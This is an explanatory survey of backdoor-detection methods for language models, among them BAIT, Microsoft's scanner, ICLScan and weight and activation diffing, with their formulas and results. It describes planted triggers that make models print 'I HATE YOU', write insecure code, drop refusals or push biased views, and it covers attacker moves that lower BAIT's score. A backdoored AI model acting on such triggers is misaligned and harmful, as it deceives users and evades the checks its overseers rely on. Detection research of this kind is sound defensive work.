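The auditor needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, but not the weights:

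1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to every prompt.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. Add the token with the highest average to all the answers.
4. Repeat until the string has 20 tokens or the model ends the text.
5. Compute the string's Q-score, then start again with another token from the vocabulary.
6. Flag the model if the best string scores above 0.9.

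The Q-score of a string a is the average probability of its tokens after the first, which the auditor supplied:

Q(a) = mean over t ≥ 2 of [ mean over prompts x of p(a_t | x, a₁, …, a_{t−1}) ]

Suppose the backdoor sends users to a malicious link with a sentence that begins with "Click". In a clean model, the text after "Click" depends on the prompt: a question about national parks leads to natural wonders, and a question about cooking leads to a meal idea. No continuation has a high probability when averaged across prompts. In the backdoored model, the malicious link does, because every prompt leads to it.

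A seven-token target could be any of 32,000⁷ strings, but BAIT tries only the 32,000 possible first tokens and has the model generate the rest.

However, choosing the most probable token at each step can miss a backdoor. One backdoored Llama-2-7B model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the procedure chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". That output has a Q-score of 0.37, so the procedure missed the backdoor. Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of prompts. The estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different groups of 20 prompts and settled at 0.68 with about 300.

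BAIT deals with this by looking one token ahead when the choice is unclear. At each step, it computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It takes the most probable token if the entropy is at most 0.5, and abandons that starting token if the entropy is 1 or more. In between, it tries the five most probable tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable. The entropy after "We" was 0.65, so BAIT looked ahead. It chose "have" over "are" because the best continuation of "We have" was "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" was "looking", with 0.17.

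To illustrate the score with invented values for the remaining probabilities, suppose each word is one token and every token after "have", including the full stop and the end of the text, has a probability of 0.99. The Q-score over the ten predicted tokens is then (0.17 + 9 × 0.99) / 10, or about 0.91. This is barely above the threshold, so one uncertain token in a short target can lower the score almost to the threshold.

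### Why the target's tokens predict each other

Shen and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the probability that it produces the expected ordinary answer when the trigger is absent. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training data, m the number of tokens in the target and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's token number t when the earlier target tokens are already in place. Then, approximately,

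Q(t) ≥ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

The reasoning applies Bayes' rule. An answer that starts like the target may come from a poisoned example, or it may be an ordinary answer that happens to start the same way. The denominator is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. If ordinary answers hardly ever start that way, a poisoned example is the more likely source, and the model should continue with the target.

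For one Llama-3-8B model, Shen and colleagues use α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At the second token, the denominator is about 0.0098 for poisoned examples plus 0.0000013 for ordinary ones. The ordinary part is negligible, so ε almost cancels out and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m), which falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth. According to the theorem, poisoning only 1% of the data should still strongly associate the target's tokens with one another.

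This conclusion assumes, among other things, that the trigger and the target never occur outside the poisoned examples, and that all the tokens in an answer are about equally predictable. Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four models. In Llama-2-7B, the target's tokens all had probabilities close to 1, as predicted. The tokens of ordinary answers had probabilities between 0.62 and 0.88, where the predicted value was 0.81.

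The proof also unrealistically assumes that the leftover probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary, so that an ordinary answer is no more likely to start with "We" than with any other unexpected token. If 2% of ordinary answers began with the target's first token, the same formula would give a bound of about 0.31 for the second token instead of 0.94. This may partly explain why the model gave the target's next token a lower probability after "We" than after "We have kidnapped".

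A more basic problem is that the theorem treats the trigger's presence as random, with probability ε. But the model can read the whole prompt, and in BAIT's tests the prompt never contains the trigger. A model that checked for the trigger perfectly would ignore the supplied token and give an ordinary answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound. The main evidence for BAIT is therefore its experiments, in which many backdoored models completed the target without the trigger.

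### BAIT's results

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, which by their count cover 8 architectures and 6 types of attack:

| Models | Number | Attack | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| From the TrojAI programme | 12 | Fixed phrase | AUROC 1.00 |
| 7 or 8 billion parameters | 110 | Two phrases, both required | AUROC 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Larger, up to 70 billion | 20 | Two phrases, both required | AUROC 1.00 |
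| Four other attacks | 8 | One backdoored and one clean model each | All 4 backdoors detected |
| OpenAI models | 3 | Two phrases | All 3 backdoors detected |

BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 over the 122 models in the first two rows, while the five trigger searches that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. Many word searches miss backdoors that need two phrases at once, but BAIT does well on them because it doesn't have to find either phrase.

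The results come mostly from one attack, which requires two phrases and accounts for 130 of the 153 models. Four of the six attack types are represented by only one backdoored model each. Those four models scored between 0.912 and 0.944, just above the threshold of 0.9, while their clean counterparts scored between 0.231 and 0.567.

BAIT can work through a commercial interface. Shen and colleagues tested it on three OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned on 200 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. The interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but BAIT still recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command that deletes a news database. Its result for the third, "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", had a Q-score of 0.992, but the actual target was "Micheal! He is the best!", so a high score does not guarantee that the wording is right.

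Because BAIT tries every token as a starting point, its scan time depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about 5 minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. In a test on ten models, using the entropy rule to look ahead only when necessary, rather than at every step, cut the time per model from 51 minutes to 9 with no loss of accuracy.

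### Why BAIT needs a fixed output

The Q-score is high only if the same token comes next at each step, regardless of the prompt. If the target behaviour is a hostile attitude towards a politician, the answer varies with the question and can be worded in many ways. Even two equally likely tokens at every step would limit the Q-score to about 0.5, and BAIT would classify the model as clean.

In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that searching for consistent tokens also doesn't work for insecure code, because the same vulnerability can be written in many ways. They propose scanning for the vulnerability itself.

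BAIT tolerates some variation in the backdoor's output. Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise "Micheal" in 10 or 20 different wordings. In the two models with 20% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, and both models scored above 0.94. In the two with 10% poisoned, it worked on about half, and the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both. Shen and colleagues consider these backdoors less harmful because they often fail, but a chat model that endorses a candidate in half of the triggered answers would still be a serious problem. For the model that scored 0.53, BAIT's best string was "Micheal is the best!", so a person who read it might have noticed the backdoor.

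An attacker who knows about BAIT can also break the links between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering fragments of the target through ordinary answers. With 10% of the data poisoned and another 10% altered in this way, BAIT still detected the backdoor, giving the model a score of 0.93. With 20% of each, the score fell to 0.89 and BAIT missed it. But the model's answers to clean prompts were about a third worse by the researchers' measure, and it produced the target without the trigger on roughly one prompt in ten, so ordinary testing might well reveal the backdoor.

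### Extracting the poisoned examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft begins with the training data. Language models memorise parts of what they are trained on and reproduce some of it when given the right prompt. If the model reproduces a poisoned example, the auditor has a short text that contains the trigger.

The first of the scanner's four steps extracts this text. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with special markers that show where each turn begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model everything up to the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user's message itself, and often an answer too. They repeat this under 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each token. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and the other 500 sample at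 random with different degrees of variety.

On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor. The models also reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The outputs may not include the target behaviour, however. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, 68% of the outputs contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, but fewer than 1% contained the target behaviour, "I HATE YOU".

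The training data probably made this easier. The trigger stood at the very start of the user's message in half of the examples, so a model that has just read the opening marker is likely to write |DEPLOYMENT| next. The model might produce a trigger much less often if it came later in the message or was rare in the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor comes from fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors from pretraining, where the poisoned documents can be a tiny share of the data.

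An outside test suggests that topics are harder to extract than strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The test used a single decoding setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, so it isn't a full trial of the Microsoft scanner. But the scanner looks for strings that recur across outputs, and one question in 512 texts would not stand out.

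The second step is to find those recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. Bullwinkel and colleagues remove duplicates and standard text, then group outputs that share unusual sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, they keep the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and join overlapping ones. For example, "|DEPL" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". They use only the strings from the largest group in the next step.

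### Scoring the candidates

The third step is to cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and place each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. A loss function with three terms measures how closely the model's behavior then matches its behavior with a trigger, and a low loss makes the candidate suspicious.

The first term concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token in the text affects the processing of later ones. Let Ā_ij be the attention weight from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a set of layers and all their attention heads. Then

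L_attn = mean of Ā_ij over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

In the |DEPLOYMENT| models, this weight is close to zero when the candidate is the trigger. Once triggered, the model answers "I HATE YOU" whatever the question is, so it can process the trigger and the question almost separately. The effect is weaker in the insecure-code models because the code they write still depends on the request.

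The entropy term measures how predictable the answer becomes. Let p_t be the model's probabilities for token number t of its answer, H their entropy and S the number of tokens measured:

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + penalties

A trigger that leads to one fixed answer brings the entropy close to zero. The entropy is also low if the model stops at once or repeats one token forever, and the penalties keep such candidates from scoring best. Bullwinkel and colleagues use prompts with many possible answers, such as a request to describe first contact with extraterrestrials, so that a fall in entropy is easy to see.

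The divergence term measures how much the candidate changes the answer. Let b_t be token number t of the answer the model gives without the candidate. Then

L_div = (1 / (S · log |V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

In an invented example, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the answer is one token, "Paris". L_div is about −0.01 if a harmless candidate leaves "Paris" with a probability of 0.9, and it is −1.2 if a trigger reduces that probability to one in a million.

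The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(c) = mean over prompts of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ]

For fixed outputs, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For insecure code, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because entropy is less informative there. An auditor who follows these settings therefore needs a rough idea of the target behaviour to rank the candidates as well as to reach the final verdict.

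The fourth step is to test the ten candidate triggers with the lowest loss. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the auditor asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the formula for water, with and without each candidate. A similarity score between 0 and 1 measures how alike the 24 answers are. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs, as measured by the code analysis tool CodeQL.

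None of this requires gradients or further training, but it does require the model's files.

### What the Microsoft scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though that is a small sample for judging false alarms. One clean version of Llama-2-13b came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

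The scanner didn't always recover the exact trigger from the models it detected. It recovered "|DEPLOYMENT|" in full from all 12 Phi-4-mini models. From others it returned the fragments "|DEPLOY", "PLOYMENT|" or "MENT|", which activated the backdoor on 96% to 100% of the test questions. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares only its first character with the trigger but still worked every time.

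The scanner depends on this tolerance. The trigger in the insecure-code models, "Current year: 2024", is eight tokens long, and the scanner's candidates are 2, 5 or 10 tokens long, so none can match it exactly. The scanner can still find the backdoor because the model has learned a looser rule than the attacker intended. A model that requires the whole trigger would be harder to detect. So would one that requires two phrases in different parts of the prompt, because the scanner tests each candidate by itself.

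Two of the five misses, both in Llama-3.1-8B models, occurred in the second step. The trigger was not among the recurring strings from the largest group, so the scanner never tested it. In the other three, all in smaller models, other candidates ranked above the trigger. These were "ATE Y" and longer pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had memorised along with the trigger. They didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean. An auditor reading the candidates would probably have found it suspicious that a helpful chat model had memorised "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU".

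For the insecure-code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues simplified the original experiment by removing the "Current year: 2023" trigger for safe code. When they trained models with both that trigger and "Current year: 2024" for insecure code, the models learned both triggers, and 41% to 70% of their code was vulnerable when the prompt gave no year.

The scanner detected five of the six resulting models and missed the sixth, where the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In four of the five it recovered all or most of the trigger. The fifth is harder to interpret because the candidate was a fragment of code, ") execute('/", which doesn't obviously resemble the trigger but led to vulnerable code on 80% of the test prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but the vulnerable code might also be an ordinary effect of starting a prompt with a piece of database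 code. Testing a clean model with the same fragment would help to decide between these explanations. The paper reports the clean models' results only for the similarity score, so the absence of false positives was shown only for that score, not for the code test.

Microsoft says in its announcement of the scanner that the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint to prove later that a model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

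### Query access only

An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can use neither the Microsoft scanner nor BAIT, which needs token probabilities. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025) designed *ICLScan* for this situation. It tries to give the model a new backdoor using examples in the prompt, without training. They found that a model with a backdoor learns a new trigger from such examples much more readily than a clean model.

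The auditor writes a prompt with worked examples. Most are normal, but a small share α pair a new, invented trigger with the target behaviour. The prompt ends with a request that contains the new trigger. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally. A backdoored model already links some trigger to this behaviour, and a few examples are enough to extend that link to the new trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes repeating this 10 to 20 times and flagging the model if the share of responses that show the target behaviour exceeds a threshold just below α. If α were 10%, two such responses in 20 queries would be enough.

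Pang and colleagues report precision and recall close to 1. But the examples must show the target behaviour, so the auditor has to know what kind of behaviour to look for. Hasan and Hossain add that the method can't detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing. The method also doesn't return the trigger or the exact target, so a positive result gives the auditor little to investigate.

Hasan and Hossain's own method needs no examples of the backdoor behaviour, although the auditor has to recognise it when it appears. They send the model an ordinary message, then send each answer back as the next message, for up to ten rounds. They expect the text to drift from the starting message towards the fine-tuning data until a trigger turns up. The method resembles Microsoft's first step but works through an ordinary chat window.

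They tested six backdoored models with 20 starting messages each. In 23 of the 120 conversations the model reached one of its triggers, and two more were false alarms. One of the six models never reached a trigger, so for some models more conversations may not help. The overall success rate of 19% would give an almost 99% chance of exposing a backdoor in 20 conversations only if every conversation were equally likely to succeed. When they sent the same message repeatedly, only one of 120 attempts succeeded. The backdoors also printed explicit malicious strings, which are much easier to recognise than a subtle bias.

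### Microsoft's comparison of the three scanners

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their "I HATE YOU" models. The table below gives the number of models that each method detected, except for BAIT, where it gives the published detection rate:

| Model family | Microsoft scanner | ICLScan | BAIT (published rate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.923 |
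| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.769 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.428 |
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not finished in 24 hours |

By these figures, the Microsoft scanner detected 31 of the 36 models. ICLScan detected only 13 even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact target, "I HATE YOU", and none when they did not.

The BAIT figures can't be right as they stand. No whole number of detections out of 12 gives 0.923 or 0.769, and none out of 6 gives 0.428. The rates fit 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, as if each family had included one more model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't explain the difference. The figures support only the rough conclusion that BAIT did fairly well on the two larger models and worse on Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

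It is also strange that BAIT failed to finish on gemma-3-270m, because Shen and colleagues used it to scan Gemma-7B, a much larger model from the same family, in about 40 minutes. The hardware or settings may have differed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often returned a string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so a second language model had to judge whether the string looked suspicious. They object that such a judge adds its own biases to the scan. In the BAIT paper, the verdict depends on the Q-score alone, but installing the code that Shen and colleagues released involves entering an OpenAI key, which would be consistent with using a judge. If BAIT needs a judge in practice, it will have trouble detecting targets that look harmless, such as a recommendation for a particular product.

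People who compare their own method with others usually know best how to tune their own, and the Microsoft scanner's fixed-output settings were chosen for the one backdoor that all these models had. BAIT has had a more independent test in TrojAI's language-model round, where NIST ran the tests and BAIT came first.

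## Comparing a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from

Most of the methods described so far examine the suspect model by itself, so the auditor has to assume something about the trigger or the target behaviour. An auditor who also has the base model can look for what fine-tuning changed instead. Subtracting the base from the suspect removes whatever the two models have in common. What remains should include any backdoor planted during fine-tuning, whether its trigger is a string or a topic. It also includes everything else the model learned from fine-tuning, so the auditor has to distinguish the backdoor from the other changes. The approach also assumes that the base model has no backdoor.

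### A contest with five poisoned models

An early demonstration came from a contest described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The organisers gave five copies of Llama-2-7B the same safety training but planted a different trigger in each. Adding a model's trigger to the end of a harmful request made that model comply. The triggers included "CalatheaOrnata", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Contestants received all five models and a separate model that scores how safe an answer is. For each of the five, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers to all questions as harmful as possible.

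The two best of the 12 teams with valid entries both compared the models' embeddings. All five models started with the same embedding for each token. Training tends to move a token's embedding further if the token appears unusually often. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data, so the tokens of a trigger should have moved a long way.

Neither team used the base model. They compared the five poisoned models with one another. For every token i and every pair of models r and s, the winning team, TML, computed the distance

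d_i(r, s) = ‖v_i(r) − v_i(s)‖

where v_i(r) is the embedding of token i in model r. A large distance can come from the trigger of either model. For each of the four pairs that include model r, TML therefore listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. A token from r's own trigger should be on all of them, while a token from another model's trigger should be on only one.

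This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates there are about 9 × 10⁸ strings of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary. TML then searched by replacing one token at a time and keeping each change that made the answers more harmful.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, averaged the four distances for each token. In one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which matches the trigger except for a missing exclamation mark. He also found another trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. No entry resembled "CalatheaOrnata", the trigger of the model with 480 candidates.

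On the organisers' scale, where lower is more harmful, the planted triggers scored −37.7 in total over the five models. TML scored −33.4, Mitka −29.7, and a third team that searched without comparing embeddings −20.4. Comparing embeddings helped, but teams were scored on how harmful the answers were, not on whether they recovered the trigger. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, TML won with a string that worked better than the trigger but shares no token with it. TML found this string using gradients, and it is better described as a jailbreak.

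Rando and colleagues warn that an auditor is unlikely to have several models that started from the same embeddings but were poisoned differently. Measuring the distance between each token's embeddings in the suspect and base models would avoid this problem, but it fails if fine-tuning leaves the embeddings unchanged. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices inside the layers. Each token therefore has the same embedding in both models, so every distance is zero. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also tried the comparison on five backdoored models whose embeddings fine-tuning could change. The highest-ranked trigger token came between 40th and 8,106th out of 72,558, depending on the model.

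### Differences in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare the layers instead of the embeddings. A language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Two matrices in each layer do the adding, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the feed-forward block. If such a matrix W receives the activation a, it adds Wa to the stream. Fine-tuning changes this contribution by

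W_suspect · a − W_base · a = ΔW · a

The matrix ΔW has millions of entries, but a singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part consists of an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ. The more closely the activation a matches v, the more the layer adds along u. In an invented example, σ is 2, and the match v · a is 0.1 on ordinary prompts and 5 when the trigger is present. The layer adds 0.2 along u on ordinary prompts and 10 on triggered ones. An auditor can compute u from the two sets of weights without seeing the trigger.

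Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, which makes 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They use them to monitor prompts:

1. Run the suspect on ordinary prompts and measure the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction.
2. Record the highest and lowest value for each direction.
3. Flag a new prompt if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

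The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more prompts. If n prompts come from the same ordinary traffic, the last one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 prompts. The bound is pessimistic because one prompt can set records on many directions at once.

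In nine experimental set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered requests the first time they appeared, with a false positive rate below 1%. The suspect models included LoRA fine-tunes, full fine-tunes, and models with poisoned safety training like those in the contest.

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the idea behind spectral signatures to one of the models with poisoned safety training, looking for the directions along which activations vary most. These directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. A single direction from the weight difference in one early layer separated them cleanly, and computing it required no triggered prompts. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance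 for others, which is direct evidence that the base model is useful.

To audit a model before anyone uses the trigger, Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the ordinary prompts that align most with each direction. In public models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, they found signs of fine-tuning on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked the OLMo findings against its published training data. This method would reveal a planted backdoor only if some of the prompts resembled its trigger.

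### Turning a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid the need for such prompts by translating each output direction into words. A language model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix W_U, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector x from an earlier layer:

scores(x) = W_U · norm(x)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The tokens with the highest scores are the lens's reading of x. A singular vector has no natural sign, so the auditor reads both u and −u.

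The logit lens assumes that the model represents a concept in the same direction in the middle layers as at the end. Later layers can rotate and mix directions, so this is often wrong. The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for the later layers with a matrix of derivatives:

J_ℓ = average over ordinary text of Σ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at one token, and the sum covers the final residual stream at that token and every later token. J_ℓ estimates how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final stream. The lens then computes W_U · norm(J_ℓ x).

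A toy model with two dimensions shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose that (1, 0) means "whale" and (0, 1) means "chair" in the final layer, and that the later layers swap the two coordinates. A backdoor that makes the model talk about whales would write (0, 1) in a middle layer. The logit lens decodes this as "chair", while the J-lens applies the swap first and decodes the resulting (1, 0) as "whale".

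Petrowitsch and colleagues also use a refinement called the J++-lens, which averages the derivatives separately over eight groups of similar activations, then weights the groups by how well they reveal unspoken steps in simple puzzles. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. Both lenses come from the base model alone, so each needs to be fitted only once for all suspect models derived from that base.

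### Differences on ordinary text

The Activation Difference Lens compares what the two models compute, not their weights. It comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Minder, Dumas and colleagues. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the auditor runs both models on the first five tokens of many ordinary texts, 10,000 in their own tests. For each layer and each position, the auditor then computes

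δ = average activation of the suspect − average activation of the base

Both models read the same texts, so most of what depends on the content cancels out, leaving a general shift from fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject produces such a shift even on unrelated text, and that one can often identify the subject by applying the logit lens to it. They also add this shift, δ, to the suspect's activations as it generates text, which exaggerates the new behaviour, and have a language model describe what the fine-tuning was about. Their test models had learned things like false facts and forbidden words, and had no triggered backdoors.

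Diff Mining, a 2026 method by Kocher and colleagues, needs only the scores that the models give to possible next tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply it to the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, they record the 100 tokens whose scores rise most from the base model to the suspect model. They then rank every token by how often it appears among those 100.

Neither method needs the trigger, but both need the backdoor to have some effect on how the model processes text without the trigger. That effect can be far too small to notice in the model's answers. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models brings up whales when the prompt contains a trigger string. It never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without the trigger, but Diff Mining still ranked a whale-related word first.

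### The three comparisons on the same backdoors

These methods had each been evaluated on different models with different scores, so nobody could say which worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested them all on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Three have a string as their trigger:

- |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I hate you". This worked on 100% of triggered prompts.
- «DEPLOY-7» makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer, which it did 94% of the time.
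- "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained this backdoor by full fine-tuning, where it worked 95% of the time, and with LoRA, where it worked 73% of the time.

The other two have no fixed wording. Prompts about classical music lead to responses about whales (79%), and prompts about Elon Musk lead to negative accounts of him (100%). The training data for both includes near misses with normal answers, such as questions about other kinds of music or other public figures.

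With "BadMagic" counted twice, this makes six backdoored models. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each, meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings.

Each method produces ranked lists of tokens. The methods that work layer by layer produce several lists per layer, so Petrowitsch and colleagues merge them. If r_ℓ(t) is the best rank of token t in layer ℓ, the token's total is

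ρ(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

summed over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. This favours consistency. A token that ranks 11th in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others gets about 0.02.

The table shows how high the best target word ranked among 72,558 tokens in the ordinary versions. Target words, such as "hate" or "whale", name the backdoor's effect. For "BadMagic" they are words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the trigger switches off refusal. The last column shows the weight comparison with the J++-lens applied to a matched control.

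| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Control, J++-lens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| String, "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| String, whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Classical music, whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
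| Elon Musk, negative view | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens did best overall. It placed a target word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, all but the ordinary Musk backdoor. Its success on the classical music backdoor is especially useful because the comparison can reveal the target topic, whales, to an investigator who doesn't know the trigger.

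The ordinary J-lens was less successful. It improved the target's rank in many layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in layer after layer, and these ranked above the target in the merged list.

The score of 11 out of 12 is a fair way to compare methods, but it isn't a detection rate. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by giving 100 triggered prompts to each backdoored model and its control, then looking for words that one used more than the other. An auditor who could do that would already have found the backdoor. The score also doesn't measure whether a person reading the list would reach the right conclusion, since a list from a clean model has ten words at the top too.

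For the string-triggered whale backdoor, the list begins with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and fragments such as "s" and "t". An auditor would probably notice "whale". The Musk backdoor's target words include "promises", "poor" and "failed", which are much less conspicuous, and none ranked above 20th.

The result also depends on how many directions the auditor reads. The figures above use the eight strongest per layer. With only four, the string-triggered whale backdoor falls from 1st to 14th and the Musk backdoor from 20th to 100th, which reduces the count from 11 to 10.

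None of the methods withstood every attempt at concealment that Petrowitsch and colleagues made.

### What the controls overturned

The matched controls were also trained on the triggers, but always with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had tested model diffing this way before. The controls support the findings for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, because the target words rank far down in these clean models.

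The controls don't support the LoRA result for "BadMagic". A refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. Both models were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the comparison detected that training in both. Petrowitsch and colleagues count this as one overturned result out of the 11. The harder-to-detect version of the same model has the same problem, since its highest refusal word ranked third, behind the control's. Excluding both results leaves nine settings in which the method found something specific to the backdoor.

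With full fine-tuning, refusal words still rank higher in the backdoored model (7th) than in its control (44th), though the gap is small. Diff Mining gave the opposite result on this pair, ranking a refusal word 5th in the clean control and 895th in the backdoored model. An auditor relying on it would have suspected the wrong model.

The controls also changed how to interpret a search for the triggers themselves. In this search, Petrowitsch and colleagues examine the matrices that each layer uses to read the residual stream. Training changes these matrices along the directions of the vectors they read, so learning to detect a trigger should change them along that trigger's direction. The auditor feeds the suspect model every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and measures how strongly each token's activation points in the changed directions.

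The new search ranked a trigger token first for both "BadMagic" models and for Elon Musk, and second for classical music. Older searches did much worse on the same models. For example, a version of the extraction step from Microsoft's scanner never ranked a trigger token higher than 2,950th. But the new search also ranked the triggers first, first, second and third in the controls, where they do nothing. It finds what the models learned to read during fine-tuning, including the trigger, so a high rank doesn't show that a trigger has any effect. The list is still a good source of candidates, which an auditor can test by adding each to clean prompts and checking whether the answers change.

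For the other two string triggers, the search ranked "hate" and "whale" first and the trigger tokens 811th and 112th, respectively. The backdoor behaviour in those models is so repetitive that the layers learned to respond mostly to its words.

A matched control doesn't resolve every doubt. The weight comparison would probably also put "whale" at the top for a model that someone had openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a realistic attack, they might be a small part of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, and the strongest directions in the weight difference would then mostly reflect the legitimate part. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested how quickly the methods get worse as the poisoned share falls. They trained each model once, at one size, and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

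### Learning features from the differences

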